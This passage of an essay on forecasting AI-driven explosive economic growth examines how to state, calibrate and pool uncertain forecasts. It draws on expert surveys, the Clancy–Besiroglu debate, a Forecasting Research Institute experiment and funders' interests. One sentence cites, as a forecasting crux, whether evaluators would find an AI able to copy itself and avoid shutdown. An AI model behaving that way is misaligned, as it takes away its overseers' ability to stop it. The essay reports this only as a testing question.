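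The remaining kind of uncertainty is how easily new evidence would change the estimate. Suppose Maria and Paul both put the probability of explosive growth this century at 25%. Maria thinks almost everything depends on whether AI can run factories and building sites without people, and she gives that a 50% chance. Her estimate would rise to 45% if it can and fall to 5% if it can't. Paul thinks politics and energy supplies matter much more, so his would rise only to 27% or fall to 23%. They should accept the same bets on explosive growth today, but once they learn whether AI can do this work, their estimates could be 18 percentage points apart.

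Maria expects to change her mind, but this gives her no reason to change it now, because her two possible future estimates average 25%. If she expected to revise upwards on average, she should already have done so.

Estimates can also change without new evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers. It notes that rewording a survey question can shift the forecast date of human-level AI by ten to fifteen years, even with the same definition. It also describes forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that went from about fifty years away to about five. That change may be a sensible response to evidence, but it shows that the earlier forecasts were easy to move.

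### What each format means

Someone who gives a probability of 25% should be equally willing to take either side of a bet at three-to-one odds. If they are well calibrated, about a quarter of the events they give a 25% chance will happen. The figure doesn't show how much evidence they have, how much they would change it after learning more, or whether anyone agrees with them.

Davidson gave only a lower limit, "at least 10%", because he wanted to know whether economics gave strong grounds for dismissing his colleague Ajeya Cotra's high probabilities of transformative AI. To answer that, he only needed to show that explosive growth could not be ruled out.

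"10% to 50%" is the most ambiguous of the four. It might be:

- the lowest and highest answers from a group of people
- the results of one calculation under different assumptions
- the probabilities that one person finds reasonable and can't choose between

A range of 10% to 50% for the probability of explosive growth cannot be an interval for the outcome, because explosive growth either happens or does not. The midpoint, 30%, has no special status and need not be the average estimate. If nine people said 10% and one said 50%, the average would be 14%.

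"Median 3.5%, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%" describes a quantity, so here the interval does refer to outcomes. But Karger and colleagues built this group forecast by taking the median of each percentile separately, so perhaps no economist gave all three numbers. The economists' upper tails also varied a lot, which the interval doesn't show. A quarter of them gave a 90th percentile of 5% or less, and a quarter gave 10% or more. Among AI experts, the top quarter gave 15.9% or more.

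### How the fitted curve determines the tail

An analyst can estimate the probability of 30% growth from three percentiles only by drawing a curve through them and extending it far beyond the highest one.

The economists' 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0% can be treated as one person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The usual choice for fitting them is a normal distribution, or bell curve. It is symmetrical, so it cannot match these percentiles exactly, because the 90th is further from the median than the 10th is. The closest fit has a mean of 3.8% and a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, and it gives growth above 10% a probability of about 0.4%.

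We can compare the curves fairly by giving the upper and lower halves of each different widths, so that every curve matches all three percentiles. The table compares a normal curve with two versions of Student's t, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails. Fewer "degrees of freedom" mean heavier tails, which make extreme outcomes more likely. The last row describes a person who expects ordinary growth but thinks there is a 5% chance of growth above 30%.

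| Curve through 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0% | Chance of growth above 10% | Chance of growth above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9% | less than 1 in 10^21 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.8% | 0.06% |
| Student's t, 1 degree of freedom | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary growth plus a 5% chance of an explosion | 5.2% | 5.0% |

All four rows match everything the person said. Their probabilities of growth above 10% differ by a factor of about six. Their probabilities of growth above 30% range from practically zero to 5%, and any probability up to 10% would be consistent with the percentiles.

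The normal curve gives such a tiny number because its tail shrinks faster and faster with distance from the centre. On the heaviest-tailed curve in the table, moving four times as far from the median only reduces the chance of a more extreme outcome to about a quarter. We can't tell which curve is right from the percentiles alone. Past US growth isn't enough to tell us either, because the question is whether AI will change how the economy grows.

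The last row seems closest to the growth models, in which the outcome depends largely on whether AI can replace nearly all labour. Someone unsure about that should expect two clusters of outcomes with relatively little in between, which neither a normal curve nor a Student's t distribution can represent.

### How the survey treated extreme growth

Karger and colleagues fitted a normal curve to each respondent's growth forecasts, mainly to study how much people disagreed. They then combined the curves into one distribution for each group and capped the tails at 10% growth so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate the variance.

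In the economists' combined distribution for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, the 90th percentile is 8.43% growth. This is higher than the median of their individual 90th percentiles (7.0%) because the combined distribution includes economists whose whole forecast is unusually high. The chart appears to show about a 5% probability of growth above 10%, far more than a normal curve through the three median percentiles would give. At least half of that 5% probably comes from the economists' answers rather than the choice of curve, because a quarter of them gave at least a 10% chance of growth of 10% or more. If everyone has equal weight, those answers contribute at least 2.5 percentage points.

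The fitted curves also revealed the contradictory answers that the team left out of its analysis of variance. Karger and colleagues say in their text that 11% to 21% of economists' distributions were incoherent, depending on the question and date, but their detailed table shows about 6% to 16%.

They acknowledge that the fitting method could cause some of this incoherence. A respondent might think the rapid scenario is 5% likely, and expect growth of about 30% in that scenario and 2.5% otherwise. This person could reasonably give 1% and 5% as the overall 10th and 90th percentiles, because the rapid scenario falls entirely within the top tenth of outcomes. A normal curve with those percentiles has a variance of about 2.4, but the gap between the scenarios alone produces a variance of about 36 (0.05 × 0.95 × 27.5²). The method would therefore classify this person as incoherent even though their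 answers are consistent. The people it removes may include some of those who take explosive growth most seriously.

This survey does not provide a probability of 30% growth. Respondents gave no percentile above the 90th, and the normal curve filled in the rest. The cap then put 11% growth and 300% growth in the same category. The forecasts also cover average US growth over five years, not world growth in a single year. Karger and colleagues built the combined distribution to show the full variation in expert views, and warn that they did not design it to be well calibrated.

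They also write that no group forecasts anything like a tenfold increase in growth. That is true of the groups' central forecasts, but those forecasts don't show how likely people think such an increase is.

About three-quarters of the economists gave a 90th percentile of 10% or less for average US growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress. To be consistent, they must put the probability of average growth above 30% in those five years at 10% or less. This is compatible with a 25% probability of explosive growth by 2100, because such growth could come in the 2030s or after 2050.

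### Whether stated intervals are too narrow

Intervals are well calibrated if they contain the outcome as often as the forecaster claims, so over many forecasts, 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the outcomes. As *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) explains, forecasters also want their intervals to be as narrow as possible, and the two aims conflict. An interval from −50% to 100% would almost always contain annual US growth, but it would be too wide to be useful.

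People usually make their intervals too narrow. Collins's *The three faces of overconfidence* summarises research in which 90% intervals routinely contained the right answer less than half the time. Experience does not reliably correct this. According to the psychologist Don Moore, in *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results*, researchers asked chief financial officers for ranges with an 80% chance of containing the return on the S&P 500 share index, and the ranges contained it less than a third of the time.

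The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident but right 23% of the time. When they claimed to be 100% certain, they were right only two-thirds of the time.

The New York Fed's analysis of the same survey is more favourable to forecasters, but only for forecasts less than a year ahead. It divides the square of each forecast error by the forecaster's stated variance, so a ratio of 1 means that the stated uncertainty was about right on average. The ratio was between two and four for forecasts one to two years ahead. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval labelled 80% would then contain the outcome only about 48% to 64% of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below 1, which means that errors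 were slightly smaller than the stated uncertainty implied.

These estimates are rough. Liberty Street Economics reports clear evidence of overconfidence about growth only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead, and for inflation the data never rule out a ratio of 1. Fitting a standard curve to the forecasters' answers also gave very different results from the post's preferred, more flexible method, especially for the longer forecasts.

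By contrast, *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) found that US professional forecasters' intervals were wider than intervals calculated from the size of past errors, by about 75% for inflation. These mixed findings may arise partly because averaging many people's distributions adds their disagreement to each person's own uncertainty. A group's interval can therefore be wide enough even if most of its members' intervals are too narrow.

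Suppose the economists' interval for the late 2040s is too narrow by the same factor as the forecasts for one to two years ahead. Its variance should then be two to four times as large, which makes the spread 1.4 to 2 times as large. The interval from 1% to 7% would widen to about 0% to 8.4% with the smaller correction and −1.5% to 10.5% with the larger.

That would be a big change for anyone planning a government budget, but it would hardly affect the probability of explosive growth on a normal curve. Even with twice the spread, the probability of growth above 30% on the normal curve in the table is less than one in a million. Overconfidence is a good reason to distrust the economists' range, but the shape of the tail affects the chance of explosive growth far more.

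### The missing record for century-long forecasts

The New York Fed's analysis covers forecasts up to two years ahead. The same group is slightly underconfident at shorter horizons and becomes substantially overconfident at longer ones. A good record of forecasting next year's growth is therefore weak evidence that anyone's forecasts for 2100 are well calibrated.

A track record for century-long forecasts would require probabilities that people stated long ago, on questions that are now settled. To check a 75-year forecast today, we would need one from about 1950, when forecasters rarely attached probabilities to world growth. Forecasts about AI are much more recent. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

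Waiting to see what happens will not reveal much about which estimate was better, because each question has only one outcome. Suppose one person gives explosive growth by 2100 a 25% chance and another gives it 10%. If it has not happened by then, the first person will have given that outcome a 75% chance and the second 90%, so the evidence would favour the second by a factor of only 1.2. By the usual statistical standards, it would take around forty independent questions to tell whether events that someone rates at 25% happen a quarter of the time or only a tenth.

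If AI caused explosive growth in one large economy, it would probably affect many others. Forecasts for forty countries would therefore tend to succeed or fail together, so they would not provide forty independent outcomes. Asking a thousand people about the same event also yields only one outcome.

Karger and colleagues included some near-term questions, such as US unemployment and inflation in March 2026, and asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The answers can reveal which respondents are badly overconfident about the next few months, but not whether those people are right to put their 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s at 7% instead of 30%.

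### One number or a range

Some forecasters prefer to publish a range of probabilities because the growth models support almost any answer, depending on how much weight each one gets, and past outcomes cannot show which weights are right. Readers may mistake a figure like 25% for a measurement when it is closer to a personal judgement that could have been 15% or 40%. A range at least makes that uncertainty visible. Sarma and colleagues go further and advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate. They compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing how likely each one is.

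The best reply is that the ends of a range are judgements too. Somebody who cannot justify 25% over 30% will also struggle to justify "10% to 50%" over "5% to 50%". Officials who prepare for several contingencies still have to decide how much to spend on each, which depends partly on how likely they think each one is. Some decision rules work with a range, but they require further choices about how cautious to be.

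Other people can also score a single number. Suppose the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes 25% has an expected penalty of 0.1875 if they say 25%, 0.21 if they say 10% and 0.25 if they say 50%. The expected penalty is lowest when they state their real belief. No equally simple rule works for ranges, and a forecaster who always says "10% to 50%" is hard to prove wrong. Single numbers also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement, because people can compare the inputs that produced them.

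However, scoring forecasts is of little use for a question that closes in 2100. Some people may also have no settled belief that a single number could describe. A person might bet on explosive growth at odds that imply 5%, bet against it at odds that imply 60%, and refuse every bet in between. If they were forced to say 25%, their answer would be more precise than their judgement.

For explosive growth, a single number still seems better than a range, as long as the forecaster also states what would change it. Maria could publish 25%, with 45% if AI learns to run factories and building sites without people and 5% if it doesn't. Paul could publish 25%, with 27% and 23% in the same two cases. If Maria published only "5% to 45%", it would look as if she knew very little, even though she knows exactly which evidence she is waiting for.

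## Combining forecasters who disagree

An average of published probabilities means little if the forecasters were answering different questions. It also doesn't show why they disagree, and the best way to combine their forecasts depends partly on the reasons.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Two people may give different growth forecasts because one expects faster AI progress, or because they disagree about what such progress would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tried to separate these causes by splitting the variance of their respondents' forecasts into four parts. They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters:

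| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Each forecaster is also unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points if progress is rapid and 0.6 otherwise.

The method in effect picks a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's curve. The forecasters give rapid progress an average probability of 25%. Forecaster A gave it four times the probability that B did, so A's growth forecast counts four times as much as B's in that scenario. Average growth is 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.2% without it. This difference accounts for 89% of the total variance.

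Most of that 89% arises because neither A nor B knows which scenario will happen. The rest comes from their different probabilities for rapid progress. If both accepted the average growth forecasts for the two scenarios, 7.6% and 2.2%, A would still expect growth of 4.4% and B 2.8%. The next table gives all four parts for the invented pair and for the real economists' forecasts of US growth in 2025–2029.

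| Source of variance | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.3% |

A and B disagree mainly about AI progress, while the economists disagree almost entirely about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Both kinds of disagreement are small compared with the economists' own uncertainty. Learning that AI progress would not be rapid would cut the standard deviation of their pooled forecast only from 1.49 to 1.36 percentage points.

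Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, had reached the opposite conclusion, which Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." His list of fourteen published forecasts makes this plausible. In twelve of them, AI adds less than 3 percentage points to annual growth. In the other two, it adds 18 and 30 points, and both come from models in which AI eventually automates all work.

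The two findings are compatible because Cunningham compared studies that assume very different kinds of AI, whereas Karger and colleagues compared people who had all read the same three scenarios.

The 0.3% also depends on how much the economists expect rapid AI progress to raise growth. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress affects growth forecasts only if growth differs between the scenarios, and the variance it adds rises with the square of that difference. The published variances imply a difference of about one percentage point. If rapid progress instead raised growth from 3% to 30%, the same disagreement about its chance would add roughly twice the total variance now in the economists' forecasts. So the analysis shows what divides economists who mostly expect ordinary growth, but it is much weaker evidence about what divides them from people who think explosive growth is likely.

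Karger and colleagues caution that the method can count disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Two respondents might give different growth forecasts because one pictures AI that only just qualifies as rapid progress and the other pictures AI far beyond that, or because one assumes much better robots. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because the written reasons suggest that most people read the scenarios in similar ways. But they accept that their sample may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations of AI.

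### Three ways to pool four forecasts

Pooling should combine people's beliefs, which can differ from their models' projections. The 30-point figure in Cunningham's list comes from GATE, a model by Epoch AI that projects 30% annual growth in world output by 2035 under its default settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect the US economy to average 30% growth over the next ten years, partly because the model may be wrong. Entering GATE's projection in a pool as Erdil's forecast would therefore misrepresent him.

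Suppose four people agree on a definition of explosive growth and give it probabilities of 1%, 5%, 25% and 60%. The mean is 22.75%. The median is 15%, halfway between the two middle answers. Another common rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 11%. To calculate it, divide each probability by its complement to get the odds, multiply the four odds together and take the fourth root:

(0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.333 × 1.5)^(1/4) = 0.128

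Odds of 0.128 correspond to a probability of 0.128 ÷ 1.128, or 11.3%. The rule uses odds because the geometric means of the probabilities would not sum to 100%. They would be 9% for explosive growth and 73% for its absence.

The table shows what happens when one of the four changes their answer.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 25%, 60% | 23% | 15% | 11% |
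| 0.01%, 5%, 25%, 60% | 22.5% | 15% | 4% |
| 1%, 5%, 25%, 90% | 30% | 15% | 17% |

The mean is the right answer if exactly one of the four people has the correct model and, as far as anyone can tell, each is equally likely to be that person. The 60% forecast supplies 15 of the 22.75 percentage points, so the mean depends mostly on how much we trust that forecast. Whether the most sceptical person says 1% or 0.01% changes the mean by only about 0.25 percentage points.

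The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to the difference between a forecast of 1% and a forecast of 0.01%. It therefore suits people who can reliably tell such small chances apart, which probably nobody can do for explosive growth. A single forecast of 0% also forces the result to zero. The rule's main advantage is that people can update before or after pooling and get the same result. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the order matters. If the four forecasters double their odds first, their average is 32%, but averaging first and then doubling the odds gives 37%.

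Typing errors and wild answers have little effect on the median forecast, which Karger and colleagues use for their main results. But the median also wouldn't change if a forecaster already above it discovered something important and moved from 60% to 99%.

The mean seems the best of the three for explosive growth. People's estimates differ largely because they trust different growth models, and the evidence cannot yet rule out most of those models. This is close to the situation in which the mean is correct.

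### Shared and separate evidence

A pool can be badly calibrated even if everyone in it is well calibrated. Karger and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting on this problem, and a small example shows how it arises. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two people each receive a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. Each of them says 80% or 20%, depending on the clue, and each is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, the mean is 80%, but the event happens more often than that:

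0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

If two forecasters start at 50% and each moves to 80% after seeing a separate clue, the event happens 94% of the time, because two separate clues rarely both mislead in the same direction. If they had seen the same clue, the correct probability would be 80%. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so we need to know what evidence each forecaster used before we can pool them properly.

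Some forecasters correct for this by "extremising", which means pushing the pooled probability further from 50%. Tests on resolved questions support the practice for short-range forecasts. In data from the geopolitical forecasting tournament that produced the first superforecasters, Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that taking the geometric mean of the odds and then extremising was more accurate than averaging the probabilities. They could use resolved questions to estimate how far to push, but no such questions exist for forecasts of the next century.

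One reason not to extremise estimates of explosive growth is that forecasters in this field share much of their evidence. Seven of the fourteen forecasts in Cunningham's list are linked by shared methods or figures. Studies from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Central Bank both adapt Acemoglu's method, and the IMF study uses almost exactly his inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model and Acemoglu both take their figure for how many tasks firms can profitably automate from a 2024 paper by Svanberg and colleagues. The Bank for International Settlements took its assumed productivity gain from two earlier studies, one by Goldman Sachs and one by three academic economists who also quote Goldman Sachs's estimate. A pool that treated these seven forecasts as separate evidence would count the same few arguments several times. People who estimate the probability of explosive growth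 also rely on the same history of world output and a handful of growth models.

The other reason is that 50% is the wrong starting point for extremising. In the example with the clues, the event had a 50% chance before anyone learned anything. Explosive growth probably starts much lower. Counting accelerations since 5000 BCE gave a rate of about 3% a century. The panel's 11% is higher, which means that the four forecasters have evidence for explosive growth. If their combined evidence is twice as strong as the pool implies, the estimate should rise from 11% to about 35%. Extremising by the same amount from 50% would lower it to less than 2%.

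### Weighting by record or expertise

Equal weights seem to waste information if some forecasters are better than others. Suppose the 1% and 5% came from superforecasters, and the 25% and 60% from AI researchers. Giving each superforecaster three times the weight of a researcher lowers the mean from 23% to 13%, while the reverse weighting raises it to 33%.

Superforecasters have the better record, but mostly on questions that resolve much sooner. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the average question in one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants stayed open for 214 days. A forecast for 2100 covers a period more than a hundred times as long. They also cite a study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues that checked experts' forecasts after 25 years. On some types of question, the experts did better than simple extrapolation from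 past rates, but their forecasts were much less accurate over 25 years than over two years or less.

People who disagree about 2100 often agree about the next few years. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, yet the two groups often agreed about short-term developments. If they make the same forecasts on near-term AI questions, they will get the same scores, so their track records on those questions can't be used to decide whose view of 2100 deserves more weight.

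The experts and superforecasters did disagree about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts predicted 2030 and the superforecasters 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in 2025, so both groups' dates were too late, the superforecasters' by more. This is a reason not to give superforecasters much more weight than experts on questions about AI, but a single question is weak evidence about which group better understands economic growth.

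Superforecasters probably still have habits that help with forecasts over any period, such as checking how often similar events have happened and keeping their probabilities consistent. These habits might justify giving their forecasts slightly more weight, but are unlikely to justify tripling it.

Expertise could instead determine whose answer to use for each step of a probability tree. Suppose economists give AI that can replace most human labour a 40% chance of arriving by 2100, and explosive growth a 10% chance if it does. AI researchers say 80% and 70%. There are at least three ways to combine them:

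| Method | Chance of explosive growth through AI |
|---|---|
| Average the two groups' final answers (4% and 56%) | 30% |
| Average each step, then multiply (60% × 40%) | 24% |
| Use the researchers for AI and the economists for growth (80% × 10%) | 8% |

Averaging the forecasters' probabilities for each step and then multiplying the averages gives 24%, the same as the main route in the tree that produces one in four. Averaging their final answers gives more because it preserves the correlation between the steps, since the people who think AI is likely are also the ones who think it would transform the economy. That correlation is worth keeping if these researchers have a clearer idea of what the AI could do, but not if they are simply optimistic about everything.

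Using each group's forecasts just for its own field is safe only if both groups have answered questions about the same clearly described AI. Otherwise, the researchers' 80% might refer to AI that does all mental work, while the economists' 10% might refer to something closer to today's systems. The combined estimate of 8% would then match neither group's view of the future.

### A debate about growth after advanced AI

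Another approach is to get people who disagree to argue until one of them changes their mind. In 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu tried this for explosive growth in *The Great Inflection?*, exchanging arguments in a shared document over several months. Clancy is an economist who studies innovation and worked at Open Philanthropy, and Besiroglu co-wrote the review of explosive growth with Erdil.

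Besiroglu and Clancy defined explosive growth as at least ten times the annual rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, lasting at least a decade. Besiroglu sees a 65% chance of such growth if AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. Clancy puts the chance at 10% to 20%, mostly for growth that only just meets the definition. Besiroglu also sees about an 80% chance of AI that matches people's abilities this century. Multiplying his two figures gives a 52% chance of explosive growth, close to the even odds in his review with Erdil. Combining the same 80% with Clancy's range would give 8% to 16%.

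Despite these different numbers, Clancy and Besiroglu both accept that standard growth models allow explosive growth when machines can replace people. They also agree that explosive growth probably requires automation to speed up a lot or become complete. They disagree about whether either will happen.

Clancy expects automation to continue at roughly its historical pace. He describes a model in which every invention requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. But ideas also get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more work every year. The two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%, much as it did while machines replaced dockworkers and human calculators in the twentieth century.

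Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and firms had to reorganise around them at great expense. AI that can do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once. Its main input, computing power, also grows as fast as people are willing to pay for it. He expects there to be enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks no more than a few decades after there is enough to automate the first 20%.

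Clancy responds with a long list of small obstacles. Robots may lag behind software, some jobs produce no data for AI to learn from, crops and clinical trials take time, and many professions require a licence. Some work, such as advertising against a rival, adds nothing to total output however well AI does it. He thinks these obstacles would together prevent explosive growth, though none would do so alone. Besiroglu argues that people could get around many of them, for instance by testing a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one after another. Clancy finds such replies too speculative to justify a high probability of explosive growth.

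Some of the gap may come from how the condition is defined. Clancy's newsletter post *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* describes the debate as being about AI that can do every kind of *mental* work, but the condition in the debate is AI that can perform most or all human tasks. If the AI can do physical work, a shortage of capable robots is no longer an obstacle. Clancy and Besiroglu could have tested how much this mattered by each giving two probabilities, one assuming capable robots exist and one assuming they don't.

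Besiroglu and Clancy still disagreed at the end of the debate. Besiroglu suggested that anything between 25% and 75% would be reasonable, which excludes Clancy's range, and Clancy gave no new figure. He proposed that they meet again once GDP per person has tripled, which would take 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

### Eight weeks of organised argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger experiment in April and May 2023 on the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The experiment is useful evidence on whether structured debate reduces disagreement about 2100, although its subject was not economic growth.

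Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls with members of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views.

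The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This slight convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' *mean* forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, further from the concerned group's.

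How much the groups converged also depends on the scale. The gap between the medians shrank by 20% when measured in percentage points, but by only 8% when measured in log odds, a scale on which going from 0.1% to 0.2% is about the same change as going from 20% to 33%.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The two groups usually differed on which questions mattered most, so evidence that settled one side's doubts would often not persuade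 the other.

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Misunderstanding does not explain much of the disagreement, since participants could summarise the opposing arguments well.

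Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to more general beliefs. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight. At the end of his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy similarly says he doubts that mathematical models can forecast a world so far outside historical experience. Growth statistics from the next few years will not settle this disagreement about how far to trust theory.

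The project's organisers chose only 22 participants, and chose them because they disagreed strongly, so the results may understate how much debate would move more typical forecasters. Disagreement about growth could also be easier to reduce, because new economic data come out every quarter. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) takes this more hopeful view and traces the spread of growth forecasts to three assumptions whose predictions people can already test. But Rosenberg and colleagues' participants found questions about near-term economic effects among the least useful, and the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu ended much as theirs did.

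### Moving towards an equally informed opponent

Forecasters who still disagree after arguing each have to decide whether the disagreement itself is a reason to change their estimate. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, meaning that they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

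One side in the philosophical dispute holds that peers who disagree should move towards each other's views. The philosopher David Christensen (not the Christensen who surveyed growth experts) gives the example of two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. Neither should stay confident in their own answer, since either could have made the mistake.

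Adam Elga adds that people should not favour their own answers, because doing so would lead to an absurd conclusion. Suppose the friends disagree about a hundred bills, and one of them concludes each time that she was probably right. She would then have to believe that she is better at arithmetic than her friend, although nobody has checked a single bill.

Thomas Kelly argues that splitting the difference leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10%, and one person correctly says 10% while another mistakenly says 60%. If both must move to 35%, the first has to give up a correct answer, and the second ends up with an equally reasonable belief despite reasoning badly. Kelly accepts that disagreement is evidence of a possible mistake, but thinks people should weigh it together with everything else they know.

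Kelly's point is most useful to a forecaster who can identify a specific error in the opposing argument, such as counting the same uncertainty twice. A forecaster who only finds the opposing conclusion implausible doesn't have that reason to keep their estimate unchanged. Many disagreements about explosive growth are of this second kind, so the forecasters at the panel's extremes, 1% and 60%, should probably move some way towards the others.

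It is harder to say how far forecasters should move toward each other's estimates, because no track record shows which of them are equally reliable. Elga allows that when a dispute extends to many related questions, each side may reasonably doubt that the other is equally reliable. Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about growth, and also about regulation, experiments and the value of growth models, so each could make that argument about the other. Anyone could easily use the same argument to dismiss an inconvenient opponent.

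People who agree to meet halfway still need a rule for pooling their estimates. The midpoint between the initial medians of Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups is 12.6% using the arithmetic mean, but 1.8% using the geometric mean of odds.

When forecasters move their estimates towards each other's, they also make later pooling less informative. If all four panel members adopted the panel's mean of 23%, a newcomer might mistake their agreement for four independent estimates. Forecasters can prevent this by publishing both the estimate they reached alone, which others can pool, and the one they hold after considering everyone else's.

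## Allowing for the interests of those who publish

A pool of forecasts can include only those that somebody chose to make and publish. The people who make and pay for forecasts of explosive growth often have a stake in the answer, and so do the institutions that forecast ordinary growth. A stake is a reason to check for bias, but it doesn't prove that bias exists or show how large it is.

### One funder behind three studies

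Open Philanthropy published Davidson's report, supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review and paid for the Karger survey. Its grants cover several causes, including risks from advanced AI. Davidson explains that Open Philanthropy wanted to estimate when transformative AI might arrive because this would help it choose between those causes. Holden Karnofsky, then one of its leaders, prompted the report. Ajeya Cotra, whose high probabilities the report was meant to test, guided Davidson throughout.

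The colleague whose forecast was being tested had a conflict of interest because he or she helped to supervise the test. Open Philanthropy had already committed money to AI risk and would have found it awkward to learn that AI would hardly matter. But it also had a strong reason to want the truth, since it planned to use the answer to decide how to spend its own money. A company that commissions a study to impress customers has much less reason to care whether the study is right.

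The results don't suggest that Open Philanthropy paid for one particular answer. Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds are well above Davidson's best guess of 30%, while the median forecasts in the Karger survey are far below explosive growth. Matt Clancy, who argued against explosive growth in the debate with Besiroglu, also worked at Open Philanthropy. The funder may still have influenced the research more subtly, by deciding which questions people had the time and money to study.

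The same people also appear repeatedly. Anton Korinek and the researcher Carl Shulman commented on both Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's review, which Davidson also commented on. Phil Trammell reviewed Davidson's drafts and later co-wrote the Karger survey. Basil Halperin, another co-author of the survey, has written a paper on automated research with Davidson. Such ties are normal in a field with few specialists, and expert comments usually improve a paper. But a mistake that everyone in the group makes, for instance about how easily machines can replace people, could survive several rounds of review. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about forecasters and AI companies, whose shared social networks and incentives can lead them to the same errors.

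### From forecasting automation to selling it

Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Besiroglu had left Epoch AI, which he co-founded in 2022, to lead a start-up called Mechanize. He founded it with Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also commented on the review. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* that its goal is "the full automation of the economy". They estimate the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total earnings of the world's workers, and say that automating all labour would probably cause explosive growth.

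In August 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) described talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. A month later, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026) cited a Business Insider report that Google had completed the deal to hire Mechanize's staff. According to his LinkedIn profile, Besiroglu has worked at Google DeepMind since August.

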